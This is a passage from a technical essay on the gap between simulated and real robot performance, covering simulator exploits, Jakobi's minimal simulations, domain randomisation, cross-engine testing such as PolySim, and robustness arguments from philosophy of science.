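One cause was that agents exploited how the simulator handled collisions. A Habitat agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Agents trained with sliding learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles. The path score exaggerated the benefit because it measured each step as a straight line, even through a wall. One such agent, guided by a colour camera, scored 0.80 in simulation, almost matching the 0.81 of the best agent with a depth sensor. On the robot, the colour-camera agent scored 0.61 and the depth-sensor agent scored 0.74.

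Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off at 11 levels of motor noise. With no sliding and no noise, the correlations rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and only five pairs changed order. Removing the sliding was clearly right, but they picked this combination from 22 because it best matched the same nine agents, so the optimiser's curse applies to the new correlations too. They also suspect their noise model was wrong, since real motors are noisy yet zero noise fitted best.

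One proposal is to judge simulators by how well they predict real results instead of by how realistic they are. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to separate these two criteria. Engineers usually fit a simulator to predict motion accurately, without accounting for which parts of the motion matter for a policy's decisions.

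Later studies, mostly of robot arms, show that the correlation depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the real set-up. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation of the actual tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five policies that use camera images to follow instructions in everyday language, and found average rank correlations of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. The simulator that averaged 0.58 ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

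Some recent results look much better. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ranked five policies in the same order in simulation and on the robot, and *DREAM* (2026) did so for three policies on each of two tasks. These rankings cover few policies, though. Three policies would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and five would do so one time in 120.

A correct ranking doesn't make the scores accurate either. Every policy in *SO-101 Bench* did better in simulation than on the robot, while most in *DREAM* scored 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation. A correct ranking also doesn't show that a policy succeeds in the same way in both settings. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but in different ways. Someone choosing between policies can ignore that difference unless they also claim to have discovered a new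 way of moving a spoon.

The recent correlations are also weaker evidence about surprising strategies than they appear, because most of these policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. That training did not reward them for finding the simulator's faults, whereas the Habitat agents that trained with sliding were rewarded for it. A simulator could rank imitators almost perfectly and still overrate the highest-scoring policy from a long search. To test this, researchers would have to pick policies for their high simulated scores, as Mouret and colleagues did, and run them on the robot.

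## Varying the simulator during training

The Habitat agents learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles because every simulated wall let them slide along it. If some walls had stopped them, the trick would have failed in part of the training and earned a lower score. Engineers can introduce this kind of variation on purpose. A policy can't rely on anything that changes at random from one trial to the next, so if it still succeeds, it must be relying on what stayed the same. If those constant features also hold for the robot, the policy should transfer.

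### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Jakobi turned this idea into a method for evolutionary search. He varies the implementation aspects of a simulation, which have no basis in reality, so widely that a controller does best by ignoring them. He varies the base set aspects, which model real interactions, only slightly. The builder sets the size of this smaller variation according to how wrong they think the model might be, so controllers have to tolerate that much error.

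The simulator has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his colleagues added more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced. Because the extra noise was there in every trial, some controllers evolved to use it, scored well in simulation and then failed badly on the robot.

Jakobi's "radical envelope of noise" hypothesis is that a controller that performs reliably under this kind of variation will transfer, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. If he is right, builders can use very crude and therefore very fast simulations, which he calls minimal simulations.

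Jakobi first tested the hypothesis on the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. It drove down a corridor, passed a beam of light from the left or the right, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction, so it needed to remember where the light had been. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. The virtual robot drove along one straight corridor, and the program then moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. It had another wall behind it, where a real robot at the junction would have an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so that no controller could benefit from them. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, its length, the starting angle and the speed of the wheels.

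Each score was an average over ten trials, with a bonus for turning the right way. A controller that ignores the light and always turns left earns all ten bonuses, on average, once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ evaluations. Since a run involved roughly 300,000 evaluations, such lucky scores could easily occur. Jakobi's program reduced their effect by retesting both parents whenever they produced offspring.

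Evolution took about four hours, compared with over 17 months for the same number of trials on a physical robot. Jakobi then ran one of the evolved controllers 60 times on the Khepera, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it succeeded every time. The narrowest corridor was narrower than any in the simulation. This is a remarkable result for such a crude program, although 60 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

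The second test used the gantry robot at the University of Sussex, a camera that hangs from a frame and moves around an arena as if it were on wheels. The robot had to approach a white paper triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Jakobi's colleagues had previously evolved controllers on the robot itself. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in good lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps.

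In Jakobi's simulation, a camera pixel that pointed at a wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and a pixel that pointed at either shape returned 14 or 15. Within those ranges, the values sometimes changed over time, sometimes changed as the robot turned, and sometimes stayed fixed for the whole trial. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return any value. Jakobi also varied the camera angle, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum, because the real machine had a warped mirror and rails that stuck.

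The evolved controller turned on the spot until it saw the triangle and then drove towards it. It succeeded in 98 of 100 real trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi's body blocked the lights. In three others the robot was slow to lock on to the triangle and ran out of time.

These results support the method, but the simulation can be "however inaccurate" only if the builder knows where it is inaccurate and roughly by how much. The builder must find all the implementation aspects, which Jakobi considers the hardest part because many are unintended side effects of the modelling, and must vary the base set aspects enough to cover their errors. An engineer who has never thought about damping in the hopping leg can do neither.

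A minimal simulation also restricts what a search can discover. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved walking for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors and reports that it transferred perfectly. He didn't model what happens when legs clash or the belly drags on the ground, because a robot that walks properly does neither. This simulation therefore could not have revealed a good gait that involves sliding on the belly, if one exists. Jakobi himself notes that how a builder models the sensors affects which strategies can evolve. His method is therefore better for obtaining a behaviour that someone can describe in advance than for finding one that nobody has imagined.

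### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning has a close relative of this method called domain randomisation, which means training one policy over many versions of a simulator whose parameters are drawn at random. With $\theta$ and $\xi$ again for the parameters of the policy and the simulator, and $p$ for the distribution of $\xi$, training looks for

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

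Engineers can vary the simulator during training and optimise the agent for the highest average score over all the versions. *Physical AI* credits this approach with much of today's transfer from simulation to the real world, and cites early papers by Tobin and colleagues (2017) and Peng and colleagues (2018). Engineers can randomise what a scene looks like, how things in it move, or both. For example, if a table's colour changes in every trial, a network that has to find a cup on it must learn to use something other than that colour.

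A high average score is a weaker requirement than Jakobi's reliability. A policy that scores 100 in nine versions out of ten and 0 in the tenth averages 90, so training for the average favors it over a policy that scores 85 everywhere. If the robot resembles the tenth version, the favored policy fails. *Physical AI* adds that a range containing the true value helps little if the program almost never draws a value near it. It also recommends changing each parameter as often as it changes in reality, so the program would draw a new sensor error for every reading but keep the same mass for a whole trial.

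In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomisation to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Its program chose the ranges for the simulator's parameters partly by itself, widening each one whenever the policy performed well enough within the current limits. This made the task harder as the policy improved. The final ranges show how much variation the policy could cope with, but not whether the real hand's properties fall within them.

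According to *Physical AI*, in ten trials the physical hand solved cubes that needed 15 face rotations six times, and the hardest cubes, which need 26, twice. Small failure rates compound over many rotations. If each rotation succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the hand would complete 15 rotations in 63% of attempts and 26 in 45%. The hand also had help from sensors inside the cube. A conventional program worked out which face to turn next, so OpenAI learned about handling a cube rather than solving one.

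Many policies trained this way have a memory, which lets them adapt to each version of the simulator instead of using a single compromise for all of them. If an object slides further than expected after a push, for example, the policy can treat it as slippery from then on.

### MolmoBot and variety on a large scale

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, challenges robotics researchers' doubt that simulation alone is enough to train robots that handle many kinds of objects. Ai2 generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in a collection of more than 200,000 indoor scenes, with random lighting, textures, friction, joint damping and camera positions. It trained its MolmoBot policies on these demonstrations, then ran the policies on physical robots without further training.

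In 120 real-world pick-and-place trials, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2% of the time. The comparison model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded 39.2% of the time, although its training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. To test whether the data or the design explained the gap, Ai2 also trained a network with the older $\pi_0$ design on simulated data alone. It succeeded 46.5% of the time and did significantly better than the original $\pi_0$. The simulated data clearly helped, but since MolmoBot also learned from simulated data, much of the rest of its lead probably comes from its design.

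Opening doors was harder. A policy that specialised in this task succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. On the physical robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interfered with those trials.

Ranjay Krishna, who leads the Ai2 team, says in The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* that the gap between simulation and reality shrinks when researchers greatly increase the variety of environments, objects and camera conditions. The experiments in *MolmoB0T* support this only in part. More demonstrations improved performance on the real robot. But when Ai2 kept the number of demonstrations fixed and raised the number of object classes from 10 to 100, performance improved in simulation but soon levelled off on the robot. Adding environments had little effect in simulation or on the robot.

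Each of those real measurements came from only 30 trials, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Ai2 suggests that differences in object shape matter more than differences in surroundings, and that the pretrained vision network may already handle unfamiliar rooms. None of the three comparisons tested whether randomising friction or damping helped.

MolmoBot is good evidence that a policy can learn useful skills from varied simulations without real data. It is much weaker evidence about surprising strategies, because its policies learned by imitating scripted motion planners, not by searching for high scores.

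### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked when this kind of training is certain to work. They measure how much less reward the trained policy earns on the real system than the best possible policy for that system would earn. This shortfall differs from the reality gap, which compares one policy's scores in two places. If each step pays at most one point, the shortfall over $H$ steps can't exceed $H$. With $M$ versions of the simulator, Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most of the order of

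$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any situation to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, a task four times as long only doubles this limit, so the loss per step halves. If any two versions behave measurably differently somewhere, the limit grows even more slowly with the length of the task.

The proof compares the randomised policy with one that spends its first steps working out which version it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this second policy never loses more than $C$ points in any version. The randomised policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ versions total at most $MC$. In the worst case, all of that loss falls in the real version. With 100 versions and a $C$ of 2 points, the randomised policy could lose 200 points on the robot.

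The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- One of the versions behaves exactly like the real system.
- Training finds the policy with the best possible average.
- The policy has a memory, so that it can identify the version it is in.
- The robot can always get back to any situation from any other.

The last assumption excludes robots that can break themselves. Chen and colleagues show that without it the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, which makes the guarantee worthless. When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero, so the policy must score about the same in versions close to reality, and the program must draw such versions reasonably often.

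Variety has a price in this theory. Again ignoring the logarithm, ten times as many versions makes the limit about 32 times larger. This is a worst case and may be far too pessimistic for an actual robot. Still, it led Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, to study an alternative to choosing wide ranges by hand. An engineer first records the real system, noting each state $s_i$, the action $a_i$ and the next state $s'_i$, and then picks the distribution that makes those recordings most probable:

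$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[P_{\xi}(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right]$$

Here $P_{\xi}$ is the probability that the simulator with parameters $\xi$ assigns to what happened next. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters as the data grow, assuming that the simulator can represent the real system and that no other distribution over the parameters would explain the data equally well. Robots often violate the second assumption. *Physical AI* notes that different combinations of motor strength, load and control settings can produce almost the same motion.

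### When variation rejects a real discovery

Suppose the hopping leg's ordinary gait reaches 20 cm regardless of damping. The vibrating gait reaches 40 cm if the spring loses less than 20% of its vibrational energy during a flight, and 10 cm if it loses more, because the leg then lands out of step. The real spring loses 13%, so the vibrating gait works on the real leg.

The engineer hasn't measured the spring and has to guess a range for the loss. A policy with memory can try the vibrating gait on the first of 20 hops and return to the ordinary one if it fails. These are the average heights when the program draws losses evenly from each range:

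| Energy lost per flight | Ordinary gait | Vibrating gait | Policy that tries it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30% | 20 cm | 30 cm | 33 cm |
| 0–90% | 20 cm | 17 cm | 24 cm |

Both ranges include the real value of 13%. Training with the narrower range finds the vibrating gait, but training a policy without memory on the wider range produces only the ordinary gait, so the engineer never learns of a strategy that would have doubled the height of the real hops. A policy with memory does find the vibrating gait on the wider range, but only because a failed attempt results in nothing worse than one low hop. If landing out of step broke the leg, avoiding the vibrating gait would be the right choice.

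*Physical AI* warns that varying the simulator too widely produces cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur on real robots. Measurements of this effect are harder to find than warnings about it. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained two policies to balance a pole on a simulated drone, one with fixed physics and one with masses, inertias and motor delays that varied by up to 10%. The second scored slightly lower in training, 398 points against 428, which Haridevan and colleagues describe as more conservative learning. That difference is small compared with the spread of more than 130 points in each policy's scores, and it may only mean that the varied task was harder. In tests with varied physics, the second policy scored 643 points and the first 440. A little variation therefore seems to have helped much more than it hurt, at least in simulation, but the experiment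 doesn't show what much wider variation would have done.

Too much variation can also stop the search from finding a reliable controller. When Jakobi first tried the gantry task in simulation, he used the same type of neural network that his colleagues had evolved on the machine itself. Repeated runs produced no reliable controller, and he had to switch to another type of network.

A surprising strategy that disappears after retraining with variation was therefore not necessarily an exploit. It may have depended on an error, but it may also work only under certain real conditions, or the search may have become too hard. Running the original saved policy in the varied versions rules out the third possibility, because it involves no new search. Plotting the score against each parameter, instead of averaging over all of them, also helps. For the hopping leg, the plot would show a sharp drop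 at a loss of 20%, so the engineer would know which property of the spring to measure and what value would make the gait worth building.

### Errors that every version shares

Varying the simulator tests a strategy only against the things that vary. A strategy that still works may depend on an error that every version of the simulator shares, such as the hopping leg's missing damping or the movement rule behind box surfing. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable, which no choice of parameter values can correct.

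Some shared errors are easy to vary once someone thinks of them. By Jakobi's rule, for example, the time step should change from trial to trial. A gait that depends on energy from the integration rule would then lose its advantage in many trials. But engineers usually vary parameters they recognise as physical. *GzDRL* lists masses, inertias and motor delays, and *MolmoB0T* adds friction, damping and the look of the scene. A fault in the collision code, like the one that threw Sims's creatures into the air, isn't a parameter, so exposing it may require changing the engine.

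## Repeating the result in a different simulator

Repeating a result in an engine written by other people can expose some of the errors that randomising parameters leaves in place. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *PolySim* that randomisation within one engine doesn't change the contact solver, the integration rule or the motor models. A second engine will differ in at least some of these.

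To test the vibrating gait, the engineer would build the same leg in a second engine, load the saved policy and measure the hops without further training. If the second engine uses a different integration rule and the leg still hops twice as high, the engineer can stop suspecting the first engine's rule. The test would not reveal the missing damping, because the engineer would copy the same description of the leg into the second engine.

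Copying over the ordinary gait as well helps explain a failure. If both gaits fail, the likely cause is a mistake in the copying, such as giving joint angles in degrees when the new engine uses radians. If only the vibrating gait fails, it depends on something that differs between the engines.

### A second engine as a filter

Many teams train policies in one simulator, check the best ones in another and put only those that pass on a robot. *Bridging the Reality Gap* describes this approach with the Nao, a small humanoid that learned to kick a ball. The hope was that if a behaviour exploited a weakness in one simulator, testing in the other would reveal it. According to Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, the controllers evolved in the V-Rep simulator, and the successful ones then had to work in a second simulator, Webots. These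 controllers did better on the real robot, but only after people had corrected an instability by hand.

Boeing and Bräunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, proposed evolving controllers in several engines at once. The differences between the engines then set the range of variation that a controller has to tolerate, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it. Collins and colleagues report that Boeing evolved a controller for an underwater vehicle using software that gave several engines a common interface. The weakness is that the engines may differ less from each other than they all do from the real vehicle.

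Tests of self-driving software show how much the choice of simulator can matter. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a comparison in which two driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, gave inconsistent results about when a pedestrian-detection system behaved unsafely. Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project that trained driving policies in CARLA, a detailed simulator, and used a cruder one to estimate how they would perform on a small real vehicle. The estimates were useful but not reliable enough to replace real tests. Swapping the roles of the two simulators, so that policies were trained in the cruder one and checked in CARLA, worked much less well.

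### Simulator lock-in

Some teams find a second simulator too much work to maintain. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) explain in their position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* that engineers spend a lot of effort tuning joint friction, motor settings and delays until a simulator matches their robot. Because solvers differ, values that are right for one simulator may be wrong for another, so the team would have to repeat the tuning. Teams therefore settle on a single "validation sim", which limits their research to what that simulator can do. The paper calls this simulator lock-in.

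Lock-in also makes a cross-engine test harder to interpret. If a strategy works in the carefully tuned engine and fails in a neglected one, a flaw in the neglected engine may have caused the failure. Tuning both engines doesn't make them interchangeable. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) fitted engines to recordings of a real system and found that different engines still did better on different tasks.

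Morgenstein and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker Apptronik, propose using two simulators for different stages of training. They first trained a walking policy for Apptronik's Apollo humanoid in IsaacLab, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. The simulated robot was simplified, with no joint friction, delays or limits on motor torque. They then trained a second policy to follow the predicted poses in a validated MuJoCo model, and ran that policy on the real robot without further training.

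They wanted the simplified robot because large humanoids are hard to train under realistic limits. By their estimate, the control stiffness a robot needs grows with the fourth power of its size, while motor torque grows only with the third. The random movements of early training therefore reach the torque limit much sooner in a robot twice as large.

They give no success rates for Apollo. The original policy was also never run in MuJoCo, which matters when judging a discovery. The second policy may reach the same poses with quite different forces, so its success is evidence for the movement rather than for the controller that first produced it. A leap that needed unlimited torque would have to change in MuJoCo or would fail there.

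### How well policies survive a change of engine

In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used five standard tasks that already existed in more than one physics engine. For each combination of task and learning algorithm, they trained 100 policies from different random starting points in each engine. They then ran every policy 100 times in every version of its task.

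In the simplest task, a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole upright. These are the average scores, out of a maximum of 200, for a common algorithm called PPO. "Gym" stands for equations written directly into OpenAI Gym, a collection of training tasks.

| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

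Real machines can balance poles, so the strategy doesn't depend on a simulator exploit. Yet pole-balancing policies trained in Bullet lost 87% of their score in Gym and 93% in ODE, apparently because they had fitted their timing or forces too closely to Bullet. A strategy can therefore be sound even if a particular policy that carries it out fails in another simulator. Repeating the search in the other simulator helps to show whether the strategy fails there or only the policy does. In this case the search succeeded in all three simulators, producing policies that scored above 190 in the simulator where they were trained.

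The result also depends on which simulator is used for training. On a similar task with the algorithm TD3, policies trained in MuJoCo scored 112 out of 200 in Bullet, whereas those trained in Bullet scored 2.4 in MuJoCo. Scores also vary by chance among policies trained in the same simulator. Most of the PPO policies trained in ODE reached 200 in Gym, but enough did badly to bring the average down to 118. An investigator should therefore transfer several policies that use the strategy, not just one.

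Some of the failures have little to do with physics. In the Bullet version of a task with a four-legged "ant", most of the policy's inputs are dummy values. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro therefore expected policies trained on it to fail in MuJoCo, where all the inputs carry information. They also had no physical robot for comparison, so they couldn't tell from their results which engine is closer to reality.

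### PolySim: one policy in several engines

Lei and colleagues trained humanoid policies in three simulators at once (IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis) and tested them in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. The simulated robot had to copy 14 recorded movements. An attempt failed if the average error in the position of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

When tested in MuJoCo, policies trained only in IsaacSim succeeded 3.6% of the time, those trained only in Genesis 12.1%, and those trained only in IsaacGym 50%. Policies trained in all three succeeded about 56% of the time. The paper's headline gain of 52.8% is the difference in percentage points from IsaacSim, the weakest of the three. The gain over IsaacGym is 6.4 points, so an engineer who happened to choose IsaacGym would have got most of the benefit by training in that simulator alone.

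Lei and colleagues also compared their method with parameter randomisation on one movement. Policies trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomised parameters succeeded in MuJoCo 10% of the time. Training in both simulators together also gave 10%, and adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100%. Genesis evidently provided something this movement needed, but a single movement is weak evidence that adding it would help with others.

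Their theoretical argument starts from a limit on the reality gap:

$$G \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, L\, \Delta$$

Here $G$ is the largest gap for any policy under consideration, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. $L$ measures how sharply a policy's expected score can change when the robot's state changes slightly, and $\Delta$ is the engine's largest single-step error over all situations and actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction equals 99, so the gap can be large even when the error per step is small.

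Lei and colleagues then treat the three simulators as one simulator that picks an engine at random at every step. They assume that some such mixture is closer to reality than any single engine, which gives it a smaller $\Delta$ and a lower limit.

Much depends on that assumption. Suppose a real robot's next position is determined by its current state and action. The mixture's error in any situation is then a weighted average of the engines' errors, so it can't be smaller than the best engine's. Mixing lowers $\Delta$ only if the engines go wrong in different situations. For example, one engine might misplace a foot by 10 mm on landing and be exact in flight, while another does the reverse. An equal mixture is off by 5 mm on average in each phase, which halves the largest error. If both engines are off by 10 mm on landing, every mixture of them is too.

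The proof also assumes that a robot switches engines at every step, whereas each simulated robot in PolySim's training stays in the same engine. Lowering the upper limit on the gap makes a small gap more plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

Finally, Lei and colleagues ran policies on a Unitree G1, a physical humanoid robot, without further training, and report that all of them worked. They had trained these policies in several engines and with randomised parameters. The paper gives no success rates for the robot and no comparison with a policy trained in one engine, so we can't tell how much the additional engines contributed.

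### What agreement between models can prove

Biologists and philosophers have argued for sixty years about what it means when several imperfect models give the same answer. Levins (1966) observed in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that every mathematical model of a population contains artificial assumptions, and that it is often unclear whether a result depends on them. He recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share one biological assumption. If the models all lead to similar results, we have what he called a robust theorem.

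He also gave an example of a result that seemed robust and wasn't. A standard equation for the size $x$ of a population is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K}$$

where $r$ is the rate of growth and $K$ the number the environment can support. According to this equation, populations that grow faster are smaller on average, because a high $r$ also makes them crash faster whenever they exceed $K$. A quite different model of predators and prey gave the same result. But the two models agreed because both contained that accelerated crash, which may not occur in nature. Adding a term $-px$ for outside predators is enough to reverse the conclusion. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which is larger when $r$ is larger.

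Two physics engines can agree because they are not independent of each other. William Wimsatt, a philosopher who extended Levins's idea to measurements and experiments, warned that agreement between such methods is illusory.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the method itself. As Levins summarises their argument, if one of several models is true and all of them imply a result, the result is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether one is true, their agreement proves nothing. Every physics engine is false in some respect, so by this argument agreement between engines never proves a result. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, notes that Orzack and Sober also thought robustness lacked a proper definition.

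In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) objected that models are usually partly true. He split each one into a core $C$ that all the models share and a part $V_i$ that varies. If $C$ implies the result $R$ when combined with each $V_i$, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \ldots) \implies R$$

If the variable parts cover every reasonable possibility, $C$ implies $R$ on its own. For the hopping leg, $C$ might be a spring without damping and the $V_i$ different integration rules. If the gait works under all of them, the engineer has good evidence that an undamped spring makes it possible in the model. Levins agreed that observation is still needed to show whether $C$ is true, and it is false for a real leg, which has damping.

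The philosopher Michael Weisberg later defended a similar position. He treats a robust theorem as a conditional claim that a certain behaviour will follow wherever a certain structure is present and nothing interferes. He argues that such a claim can have some support before anyone tests it directly.

This leaves the problem of choosing a second model that is different enough. Philosophers had usually tried to define this difference in terms of statistical independence. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that these definitions don't capture what scientists are looking for. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, he argues that a further test helps when it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. An engineer can apply this to the vibrating gait, where the rival explanations are the integration rule and the missing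 damping. A new engine with a different integration rule can rule out only the first.

The account remains controversial when the agreeing sources are models, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines its limits in that case. Lehtinen holds that agreement between models confirms a result only indirectly and doesn't by itself make it highly probable. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement proves nothing about real legs, but an investigator deciding whether a robot trial is worth the cost doesn't need proof. Schupbach's test is the most useful one for that decision.

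### Assumptions that engines share

Before choosing a second engine, an investigator can list the assumptions that would survive the change. Common ones are:

- Rigid parts. If a robot's frame can't bend, it can't absorb vibration from a spring.
- Simple friction, with one fixed coefficient for each pair of surfaces, however hot, wet or worn they are.
- Ideal motors and sensors. Collins and colleagues mention play between gear teeth, delays and sensor faults among the usual differences between simulation and reality.
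- Missing or simplified air and water.
- The robot's description. Many teams load the same file into every engine, so a wrong mass in the file is wrong everywhere.
- The score and the rules of the task. The force that made box surfing possible would work in any engine if the programmer copied it over.

PolySim deliberately gives every engine the same friction, motor models, control settings, gravity and time step, as far as the engines allow. Matching these settings makes sense when training a policy, but a strategy that exploits a wrong friction value could then succeed in every engine.

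Collins and colleagues give a small example of simulations that agreed with each other but not with the real robot. They filmed a real robot arm with 24 cameras while it turned one joint by 100 degrees, which took about six seconds, and repeated the movement 20 times. Two versions of the Bullet engine in V-Rep both brought the simulated arm to its goal about a second too early, so comparing only those two would not have revealed the error. PyBullet, a separate simulator also built on Bullet, followed the real arm closely, so the settings around an engine can matter as much as the engine.

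### How much a pass should count

Suppose an investigator thinks that a finding is equally likely to be real or an artefact of the first engine, and that a real one would pass in the second engine 90% of the time. If artefacts pass 20% of the time, the probability that a finding is real after a pass is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 82\%$$

If the engines share a contact model and the strategy depends on contact, artefacts might pass 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives 53%, hardly better than before the test. The table adds what a failure would mean, and a third case in which real findings often fail too:

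| Real findings that pass | Artefacts that pass | Probability real after a pass | Probability real after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |

The third case may be closer to practice than the first, because pole-balancing policies did so badly when moved to a different engine. In the third case, a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%, which is too small a drop to justify discarding a strategy.

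A top score from a very long search is more likely to be an exploit, so an investigator might start with a 10% probability that the result is genuine, instead of 50%. A pass in the first case then raises that probability only to 33%.

A third engine helps if it differs from the first two. If its result were independent of the second engine's, another pass would raise the probability that the finding is real from 82% to 95%. But the artefacts that passed in the second engine probably rely on something it shares with the first. If the third engine shares it too, these artefacts might pass 90% of the time, just like real findings, and the probability would stay at 82%.

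All these pass rates are guesses, but a team that has already tested strategies on the robot can measure them. It can rerun in the second engine both the strategies that worked on the robot and the exploits that failed on it, then count how many of each pass.

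## Testing robot strategies on real machines

A strategy that passes in a second engine is worth trying on the robot. If the robot completes its task, the engineer knows that this policy works on this machine. That doesn't yet confirm the strategy, because the robot may have succeeded with a different movement, or for a reason unrelated to the surprising part of the strategy.

### Four requirements

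Suppose the engineer builds the hopping leg, loads the policy with the vibrating gait and measures hops of 40 cm. To conclude that vibrating the spring in flight makes real legs hop higher, the engineer should also establish that:

1. The movement is the one from the simulation. The spring should vibrate throughout the flight, and the leg should land just as the spring is compressed.
2. The same forces produce it. If the motor pushes much harder than it did in the simulation, the extra height may come from the motor.
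3. It beats a stated alternative over enough trials, here the ordinary gait on the same leg.
4. The advantage disappears when the engineer removes its supposed cause.

How many trials are enough depends on the size of the difference. If single hops vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the engineer wants to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two gaits, a common rule of thumb asks for about

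$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trials of each gait. With $\sigma$ = 5 cm, a handful of hops can tell 40 cm from 20 cm, but telling 22 cm from 20 cm takes about 100 hops with each gait.

The engineer could remove the cause by fitting a damper that stops the spring vibrating in mid-air, then test both gaits again. The vibrating gait should lose its advantage, while the ordinary gait should barely change. If both get much worse, the damper has probably just made the leg work worse overall.

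Researchers more often remove something from the training than change the robot or its movement. For example, they might train a second policy without a realistic motor model and show that it falls over on the real robot. This helps explain why the first policy transferred, but to learn why its movement works, they have to change the movement or the robot.

### Success with a wrong simulator

Most robot policies use feedback, which makes a successful trial harder to interpret. Take a vehicle whose speed $v$ depends on its motor's push $u$ and on drag $b$, with a controller that pushes harder the further the vehicle is below its target speed $v^*$:

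$$\dot{v} = u - bv, \qquad u = K(v^* - v)$$

The speed settles where the push equals the drag, at

$$v = \frac{K}{K + b}\,v^*$$

With $K = 20$ and a simulated drag of 1, the vehicle reaches 95% of its target speed. If the real drag is 2, double the simulated value, the real vehicle still reaches 91%. Without feedback, a fixed push that produced exactly the target speed in simulation would produce half that speed in reality.

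Feedback thus helps a controller tolerate the simulator's inaccuracies, as Jakobi's condition requires. But it also means that a successful trial is weak evidence that the simulator modeled the physics accurately.

The motor commands can reveal an error that the speed doesn't show. In the example, the real motor pushes almost twice as hard as the simulated one, so an engineer who logs forces as well as results will notice the error.

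### ANYmal: running and getting up

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, weighing some 32 kg. Its 12 joints are hard to simulate because each has a spring between the motor and the joint, as well as control software of its own. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, describe even a plain electric motor with two equations:

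$$L\,\frac{di}{dt} = V - Ri - k_e\omega, \qquad \tau = k_t i$$

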